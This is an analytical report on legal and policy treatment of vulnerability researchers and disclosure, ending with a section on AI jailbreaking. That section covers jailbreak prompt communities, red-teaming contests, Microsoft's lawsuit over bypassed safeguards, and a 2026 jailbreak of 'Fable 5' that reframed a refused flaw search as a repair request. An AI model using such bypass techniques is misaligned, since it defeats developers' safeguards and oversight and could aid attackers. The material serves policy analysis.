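DeSombre Bernsen found that researchers stay in the exploit trade for the money, for the challenge, or because they believe in the mission. The first two groups are fairly easy to attract. Bounties and contracts provide money. Contests, which the diversion programmes for young offenders also use, provide hard problems and a chance to build a reputation for solving them.

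Money is unlikely to recruit someone who publishes software on principle. Paying Zimmermann to keep PGP secret would have defeated his purpose, and only a change in government policy could have won him over. Hackers may also distrust the government, and prosecutions can make them harder to recruit decades later. DeSombre Bernsen traces American hackers' hostility to government partly to raids such as Operation Sundevil in 1990, when the Secret Service seized more than 40 computers from teenagers in 14 cities.

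Even successful recruitment may not prevent many releases. In the earlier example, 100 developers each have a 2 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous tool in a year. If the state hires 20 of them and they release nothing, the chance of at least one release falls from 87 to 80 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who accept government jobs tend to be those least likely to defy the government.

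Recruitment is more effective when few people have the skill. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit undisclosed flaws, but that only a few hundred could be trained to do it well. An agency could plausibly know many of those few hundred by name, but not everyone who can modify a published program.

### Recruits who leak or change sides

A recruit learns what the state wants to attack and sometimes how it plans to do so. Albert Gonzalez, an American caught with stolen bank card data in 2003, became a paid informant for the Secret Service and helped it break up a criminal forum. His handlers paid him, taught him how investigators worked, and mistook his help for a change of heart. While still on the payroll, he organised the theft of tens of millions of card numbers from retailers. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2010.

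Vetted professionals can betray their employers as well. In October 2025 Peter Williams pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. He had been a manager at a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. Somebody also leaked internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacks for Chinese government agencies, on GitHub in February 2024. The files included details of its targets and employees' complaints about pay.

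Outsiders also try to steal from recruits or hire them away. North Korean hackers have repeatedly targeted exploit researchers to steal their tools. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences, falsely claiming to represent the United States or one of its close allies. Researchers who asked the American government for protection found its help of little use.

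Supporters of recruitment reply that secrecy fails inside governments as well. EternalBlue leaked from the National Security Agency, which has some of the strictest vetting anywhere. A state can also limit the damage by telling each contractor only what the work requires and by disclosing a flaw once it suspects a leak. These precautions help, but they are easier to apply to a company with an office than to an anonymous seller who works through two brokers. Leaks were a much smaller risk for Cyber Fast Track, because it paid mostly for defensive tools that their developers were free to share.

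## Tolerating security research, by policy and by law

Many people look for software flaws without a contract, a bounty or anyone's permission, and most never hear from a prosecutor. How safe they are depends on why prosecutors leave them alone.

Sometimes security researchers avoid prosecution only because officials choose not to act. One British researcher got into a criminal's network during an investigation, which is an offence in Britain no matter who owns the network, and later raised this with a senior police officer. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Another officer may disagree, however, and an insurer can't base a policy on such an assurance.

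Prosecutors can announce whom they will not charge, as the Justice Department did for some cryptocurrency developers in 2025. They can later withdraw that promise, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. An exception written into law is more dependable because a defendant can rely on it in court even if the prosecutor objects, and only the legislature can repeal it. Even so, police may search a researcher's home and take the computers months before a judge considers whether the exception applies.

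### How American hacking law reached researchers

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. It doesn't define authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* describes concern among courts and commentators that the Act could reach "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws in order to get them fixed.

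Andrew Auernheimer's case worried ethical security researchers, although he was hardly a model one himself. In 2010 an associate of his wrote a script that sent guessed iPad identification numbers to an AT&T website, which returned the owners' e-mail addresses without requiring a password. Auernheimer gave about 114,000 addresses to a journalist, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, after he had served more than a year, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not settle whether requesting a page from a public website can be a crime.

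In August 2008 Boston's transit authority used the Act to get a federal judge to bar three MIT students from explaining weaknesses in the city's fare cards at a hacker conference. Ten days later another judge let the order lapse, reasoning that the Act probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, not speaking to an audience. By then everyone at the conference had the slides on a disc, and the authority had put a more detailed report by the students into the public court file.

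The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information even though he wanted it for a bad reason (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021). Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, notes that the Justice Department had been pressing the broader reading for years.

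Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that the majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a part of a system or may not. This helps a researcher who probes a service through an ordinary account, but does little for one who gets past somebody else's login. The test depends on permission rather than motive, so good intentions cannot easily excuse unauthorized access. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not say how a person must get round the gate, so it remains unclear whether a website's terms of use can close it or only a technical barrier can.

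### What the Justice Department promised

On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department made motive relevant again through a policy that tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* sets three conditions. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research.

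Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval. This requirement restrains ambitious prosecutors in distant offices and probably protects researchers more than the definition does.

The Justice Department's policy may not have changed who gets charged, since Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes it as a written version of a longstanding informal position. The policy also doesn't affect civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so the transit authority could bring the same lawsuit today. American states also have their own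 hacking laws.

### An exemption with an expiry date

Copyright law needs a separate exception, because a researcher often has to get round a digital lock to read the software inside a car or a phone. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has a permanent exemption for security testing, but it applies only if the computer's owner gives permission and the testing breaks no other law. Researchers have relied more on temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress grants every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence supports it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

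The Librarian of Congress approved a broad exemption for good-faith research in 2015 but delayed most of it for a year, a third of its three-year term. Later rounds widened the exemption, and Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* includes it in the 2024 list. That year, the Copyright Office refused a separate request to cover research on the trustworthiness of AI systems.

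Renewal has become fairly easy. Supporters file a short petition, opponents may comment, and the Office normally recommends renewal unless someone shows that circumstances have changed. The tenth round began in June 2026. By 28 October the Office had reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and any exemption it renews will last from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. A right that lapses every three years is more awkward for a hobbyist than for a company, which can plan around it. The hobbyist has to know that the exemption exists, check that it is still in force, and remember that it does not cover distributing tools.

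### What European countries require

Seven European states explicitly permit ethical hacking, and two more drop prosecutions under certain conditions. This count comes from *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a German Informatics Society paper based on three workshops and several expert interviews.

| Country | Form of tolerance | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
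| Netherlands | Guidelines and prosecutors' policy, since 2013 | Serves the public interest; goes no further than necessary; no milder method available |
| Belgium | Legal exception, since 2023 | No intent to harm; prompt report to the national cybersecurity centre; necessary and proportionate |
| Portugal | Legal exception, since December 2025 | Good faith; no financial motive; no damage; prompt report |
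| Poland | Legal exception | Acting only to secure systems |
| Germany | Reform promised | None yet in law |
| United Kingdom | Legal defence proposed in 2026 | Scanning only; stop when a flaw appears; test in person; British nationality and accreditation |

Dutch prosecutors have the longest experience of tolerating security research. In 2013 a court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for entering a medical laboratory's system with somebody else's login. The judges accepted that he was exposing a genuine weakness, but he had looked at more patient files than he needed to and had gone to the media too soon. In 2020 Victor Gevers guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, and prosecutors decided not to charge him because he had reported the weakness responsibly. Dutch law contains no exception for responsible disclosure, so he had only the prosecutors' policy to rely on, but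 a record of decided cases makes a policy easier to trust.

Belgian law offers firmer protection but covers less of what lone developers do. A researcher who meets the conditions commits no offence by entering a system, but may not publish the flaw without the cybersecurity centre's consent. The exception therefore doesn't cover someone who posts a working exploit because a company has ignored every e-mail. Poland's exception is unusual because it appears in the article on hacking *tools*. It exempts a programmer who writes such a tool solely to protect systems, which neither the Belgian nor the Portuguese rule clearly does.

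### Germany and Britain in 2026

In Germany a researcher's motive is mostly irrelevant to the offence of unauthorised access, so reporting a flaw can mean admitting to a crime. A contractor investigating a fault in the shop software of a company called Modern Solution found a database password stored in readable form in the program and used it, which gave him access to customers' data. He reported the problem, the company complained to the police, and in January 2024 a court fined him €3,000. An earlier ruling in the case had held that the password counted as the "special" protection the law requires, even though it was stored in readable form.

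In 2024, Germany's justice ministry drafted a reform to separate legitimate security research from conduct that deserves punishment (BMJ, 2024). Access would not have counted as unauthorised if a researcher needed it to find a flaw and meant to report it. Critics quoted in heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties* replied that researchers would then win in court but still face house searches, seized hardware and the cost of a trial. The government fell before parliament voted. Its successor also promised legal certainty, but in late August 2026 that was still only a vague declaration of intent, according to *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026).

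Petersen and colleagues want to make intent to cause harm part of the offence, so that prosecutors would have to look for it from the start. They would also narrow or abolish section 202c, the German ban on hacking tools, and punish only the use of such tools for illegal purposes. Requiring intent might help less than they hope. In an Austrian parliamentary debate in January 2026, a member accepted that hacking without harmful intent was not an offence in Austria, but warned that researchers could still face investigations and difficulties of proof (Nationalrat, 2026). He recalled that a government ministry was once about to report a digital-rights group to the police.

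The British government announced in December 2025 that it was considering a "statutory defence" for researchers, after years of lobbying. According to the CyberUp Campaign, which represents parts of the security industry, members of Parliament had repeatedly proposed one and withdrawn it. The King's Speech of May 2026 included the reform, but people briefed on the details were dismayed. The Record reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They could not check whether the flaw was real, although companies routinely demand proof before they act.

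Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and officials reportedly said that about 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4 per cent of the workforce. A teenager in a bedroom would not be one of them. Ministers worry that criminals would hide behind a broad defence. That is a reasonable concern, but the industry answers that none of the countries with friendlier laws has reported trouble convicting criminals. (It counts Germany among them, which may surprise German researchers.)

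The same package would let courts restrict people suspected of cybercrime before they are charged. Poireault (2026) reports in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that police expect those powers in late 2027 or early 2028. Researchers may well wait as long for their legal defence.

### Does legal fear keep flaws hidden?

In 2016 a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker to disclose a flaw. But 92 per cent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so most of the worried researchers evidently reported flaws anyway. Only 15 per cent expected a payment, while 70 per cent expected regular updates on the fix. Participation was voluntary, so people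 with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Researchers could avoid the legal risk by asking for permission first, but many companies don't reply. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked a range of companies for permission to test their products. According to Petersen and colleagues' summary of the results, more than half of the companies never answered. An independent researcher based in the EU got replies from 15 per cent in a similar attempt, and only about 13 per cent of the companies asked allowed testing without restrictive conditions. Some companies took months to respond.

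Neither study could count the flaws that nobody reported, but a German case comes closer to showing a flaw being withheld. In 2021 the researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app belonging to the CDU, then the governing party, exposed tens of thousands of people's records. She gave the party time to fix it before going public, but the party reported her to the police. The party apologised and the investigation ended without charges, but the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's largest hacker association, said it would no longer report flaws to the CDU.

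Petersen and colleagues add that volunteers who fear legal trouble now report through the club or the federal cybersecurity agency, often anonymously, and that both receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. One harm of this fear is therefore delay, which mostly affects a maker's customers. The evidence supports the claim that fear slows reports and diverts some of them, but it doesn't show how many reports fear stops.

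### From full disclosure to a deadline

Tolerating the search for software flaws is less controversial than tolerating their publication. The first centre for coordinating reports of flaws, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, opened in 1988, weeks after a student's program had disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It took reports in private, passed them to the software's makers, and published nothing until there was a fix. Without a deadline, makers sometimes took months or years to fix a flaw, while the person who had reported it heard nothing.

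Angry researchers began publishing full details of software flaws immediately, including working exploits, mainly on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that criminals often knew of the flaws already, that customers had a right to protect themselves, and that companies fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. L0pht, the group that later testified to the Senate, published flaws in the same spirit.

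In October 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the publication of exploit code "information anarchy". He blamed it for several recent worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, whose writers had used published exploits. He pointed out that an administrator does not need an exploit to install a patch, any more than a patient needs to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin. He was right about administrators in a hurry, but defenders also use exploits to test whether a patch works, and his argument assumed that a patch existed.

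By then a compromise was available. In October 2000 CERT/CC had announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the software's maker had fixed them, but would still withhold exploit code. This gave makers time to work on a fix and told finders when they could expect publication. Chris Wysopal, one of the L0pht witnesses, co-wrote a proposed internet standard for the process in 2002. The standards body declined to take it up, but an international standard followed in 2014.

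A coordination centre also does routine work that a lone finder can't. Its staff know whom to call at each company. They can vouch for a stranger's report, keep the finder anonymous, and get competitors to agree on a publication date, so that the first company to release a patch doesn't expose the others' customers. A shared numbering system for flaws, begun in 1999, lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

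In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected products from many companies, which released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain it in August, but a company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches. Working exploits appeared almost immediately, and without the coordinated release there would have been no patches against them.

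Petersen and colleagues put the usual deadline at 45 to 90 days for software, and longer for hardware. They would publish a flaw before it is fixed only as a last resort, if the maker does nothing, and then with only enough detail to create pressure. The arrangement depends on trust in the intermediary, which China's 48-hour reporting rule damages. Since September 2026, European makers have also had to report to authorities, but the only flaws they must report are those that attackers are already exploiting.

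### What publication does to attacks and repairs

Publishing software flaws speeds up their repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined CERT/CC's records with a public database of flaws and estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Disclosure also speeds up attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, which supports the old argument that keeping quiet about a flaw doesn't make users safe. But once the flaws became public, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

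As a rough example, suppose a secret flaw leads to ten break-ins a day and its maker, if not pressed, would take 300 days to fix it, for a total of 3,000 break-ins. If publishing the flaw makes a patch two and a half times as likely on any day, the average wait falls to 120 days. Immediate publication then breaks even if it raises the rate to 25 break-ins a day. If it raises the rate to 100 a day, the total is 12,000. If the maker is instead told privately that the details will be published in 90 days, and meets that deadline, the rate stays at ten a day and the total is 900.

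The range that Bilge and Dumitras found begins just below that break-even point and extends far above it. The comparison is biased against full disclosure, because their 18 flaws were ones that attackers already wanted, and many of the later attacks must have hit patched machines and failed. It still suggests why a credible threat to publish usually works better than publishing. Google's Project Zero, a research team that gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, reported that makers took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Other changes in those years may explain some of the drop.

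A flaw can remain dangerous after a patch is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used records of attacks on decoy computers and found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, while patching a publicly known one reduced them. Withholding a flaw's description after releasing the patch therefore protects people less than it seems to.

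At that point, the speed at which people install the patch matters most, and they are slow. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa and colleagues (2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten common programs on 8.4 million computers. When exploits appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14 per cent. In August 2002, the researcher David Litchfield showed exploit code for a Microsoft database at a conference, although a patch was already available. Someone apparently used his code as a template for the Slammer worm, which infected at least 75,000 machines in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes.

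Warning operators about a flaw can lead more of them to patch it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of many secure web servers, on the day its patch was released. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the disclosure in the network traffic they examined, but the first came within 22 hours after it. They then e-mailed some operators of servers that were still vulnerable and left others alone for comparison. After about a week, 39.5 per cent of the operators they e-mailed had patched, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others.

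All these measurements predate AI tools that find flaws, which have probably made rediscovery more common. The chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during a 90-day wait is about 5 per cent at the higher of the 2017 estimates, 20 per cent a year. If the rate is now 50 per cent a year, the chance is about 16 per cent. A higher chance of rediscovery favours shorter deadlines, although software makers also have more reports to deal with.

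### When nobody can install the fix

The case for tolerating publication is therefore strongest when a fix exists, someone can apply it, and publishing speeds up repairs more than attacks. Heartbleed met all three conditions. The flaw that Slammer exploited had a patch, but many owners did not know their computers contained the database. The cameras that Mirai took over often had no practical way to receive an update, so publishing Mirai's source code helped attackers and gave most owners nothing they could act on.

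Courts have struggled with flaws in chips, which nobody can patch. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University broke the security of the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transit cards and building passes. Its maker, NXP, asked a Dutch court to block publication of their paper. The judge refused, reasoning that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from describing it. Organisations that used the cards had several months' warning to replace them or add other checks.

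Five years later, two of the same researchers co-wrote a paper on Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops thieves from starting cars without the right key. They had warned the chip's maker nine months before they planned to publish, but Volkswagen went to the High Court in London, which blocked the paper in June 2013. The judge thought it would help criminals steal cars, and no software update could protect the millions already sold. The researchers had worked partly from a program that anyone could buy online, so capable thieves may not have needed the paper. The paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Carmakers could use the two-year delay to put better chips in new models, but owners of existing cars needed new hardware either way.

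## How governments have treated people who bypass AI safeguards

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which no carmaker could do with a Megamos chip. It can often block a newly reported jailbreak within days. This gives governments less reason to pursue the people who find jailbreaks, and so far they have mostly pressured the companies instead.

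### Who jailbreaks models

People began jailbreaking ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. It was easy at first, and they shared working prompts on Reddit and Discord. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 for *Do Anything Now* (2024). Only 28 accounts had refined their prompts for more than 100 days, so a fairly small group seems to have done much of the sustained work. The most effective prompts succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against the ChatGPT models of that period, and one had been online for more than 240 days.

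Many jailbreakers enjoy the puzzle. Others want fiction or sexual material that AI companies refuse to provide, or object on principle to a company deciding what adults may read. Some test models for a living or for prize money. They all post in the same places and use the same prompts, so it is hard to infer their motives from their forum posts.

The best-known jailbreaker uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator and often announces a jailbreak on X soon after a company releases a major model. Pliny also keeps a public collection of prompts on GitHub and runs a Discord server where people compare results. Time magazine put Pliny on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, far more recognition than private reports to companies would have brought.

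A jailbreak gives its user whatever the model could have provided without safeguards, so it can do more harm as models become more capable. In 2022, a jailbreak might have produced a crude joke or some textbook chemistry. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and planning attacks.

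Newer models are usually harder to jailbreak, but progress has been uneven. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Few people have the skills of AISI's testers, but once somebody publishes a working prompt, others can use it until the company blocks it.

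### Looking for an offence

No government is widely reported to have prosecuted someone for jailbreaking alone, although a minor case in a local court could easily have escaped notice. In the known cases, prosecutors charged people with other crimes. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended sentence for creating ransomware, which he had got chatbots to help him write. The developers of Alien Chat had written instructions to get past a model's restrictions, but a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit.

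Police also learn about crimes from what people type to a model, whether or not they jailbreak it. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic passed on a conversation that allegedly contained a threat to attack a sheriff's office. Such a threat could also be a crime if made in a letter.

Existing laws fit jailbreaking poorly. The American hacking law punishes unauthorised access, but a jailbreaker usually has an account and is allowed to send the model messages. The Supreme Court's gates-up-or-down test leaves it unclear whether breaking the company's terms of use makes this access a crime. British law might reach further. Section 3A covers data as well as programs, so it could arguably apply to someone who posts a prompt that unlocks hacking help if they believe others are likely to use it to break into computers.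 It would not cover a prompt that unlocks insults or pornography.

Companies have done most of the enforcing. Their terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and they can close an account without proving anything in court. They also watch for jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts. A ban is a serious penalty for researchers whose work depends on access, though people who can open another account lose little.

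### Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected leaked credentials from public websites and used them to enter customers' paid AI accounts. Some members wrote tools to bypass the safeguards, and others adapted the tools and sold access. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the number of harmful images in the thousands.

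The court kept the case secret until mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The court also let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then blamed one another, and several apparently e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over them partly because companies in Virginia manage the ".org" and ".net" addresses the defendants had used. It dropped a developer in Illinois from the lawsuit to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to American and foreign police. As of December 2026, no final judgment or criminal charges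 from those referrals were widely known.

The stolen credentials made this a fairly ordinary hacking case. Microsoft accused three of the users of unlawful access, though they did not seem to have made any forbidden images. But it also sued under the DMCA, the copyright law used in the American DeCSS case, alleging that the defendants had bypassed its technical protections. If a court applied that theory to content filters alone, someone who jailbroke a model through their own paid account could be liable too.

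### Inviting people to attack

Governments have encouraged jailbreaking under controlled conditions. In August 2023 the White House backed an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to make AI models from eight companies misbehave. The tasks included getting the models to make false claims and reveal private information. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 15 per cent as successful.

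In spring 2025, AISI co-sponsored a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants attacked 22 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The prizes came to about $170,000, or less than $3 per successful attack.

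Companies' own contests are more selective about whom they pay. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to defeat a new set of safeguards. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That averages about $15 per hour of effort, though nearly all the participants earned nothing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

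These contests probably don't stop many people from publishing jailbreaks, because those who enter are already willing to cooperate. They are useful because companies can block the techniques that contestants report, which stops criminals who would have found them later from using them.

### A safe harbour and a refused exemption

Researchers who work outside these contests risk losing their accounts. The image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its model would reproduce scenes from films. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed a letter supporting it.

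Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the usual disclosure rules. Under its technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts. Companies cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both type the same requests, so the proposal suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers beforehand. It also calls for a fair way to appeal against a ban, which anyone without an institution would depend on heavily.

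The same year, the Copyright Office considered a DMCA exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department's computer crime section had written in favour of protecting such research. The Office refused the exemption in October 2024, largely because the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which a copyright exemption would not remove. The Office also doubted that typing an unusual prompt counted as breaking a digital lock. Two months later, Microsoft sued under the same statute. A researcher could reasonably have wanted the exemption as insurance, even if the Office's reading of the law was right.

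The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy offers some reassurance to people who bypass AI safeguards, but it was written for flaws in computers. It is uncertain whether a model that will explain something dangerous has a flaw of that kind.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. When they block a sensitive request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

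Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had stopped the model from refusing but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers.

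Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had also found a way past some of the safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

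The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. all users had lost access to Fable 5.

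There are conflicting accounts of the government’s reasons. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew somebody might jailbreak the model and released it anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) quotes one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in its talks with officials.

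Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and repair security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

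Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to telling them promptly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

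### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the jailbreak helped make a cyberweapon work. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is sound, but it doesn't establish how much an adversary would gain.

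Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. The company later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

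Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with published flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but agreed to a related request to help with repairs. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks no one can block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

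Her test scripts and Sacks's cyberweapon may well be the same thing. A script that tests a patch by attacking the flaw is an exploit, and its danger depends on who runs it and whether the target has been patched.

Moussouris's description is the most detailed public evidence from someone outside the companies and the government. She told a journalist that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years arguing against export controls on security tools. Anthropic made the comparison with other models, although the experts who signed the letter also said that other models could reproduce the results. The jailbreak looks minor from the public evidence. The suspicion about China, if true, might have been a better reason for alarm, but it concerned access to Mythos, which a new classifier on Fable 5 would do little to address.

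### Two scales for severity

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak. CNAS proposed a scale on 26 June, and Anthropic and its partners published a draft of their own after Fable 5 returned. Each scale has four axes, and the two sets mostly overlap.

| Question about the jailbreak | CNAS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
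| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth |
| Does it work in one exchange, a conversation or a long task? | Depth | No separate axis |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Diffusion | Discoverability |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level to account for something the formula misses, such as the lack of a quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

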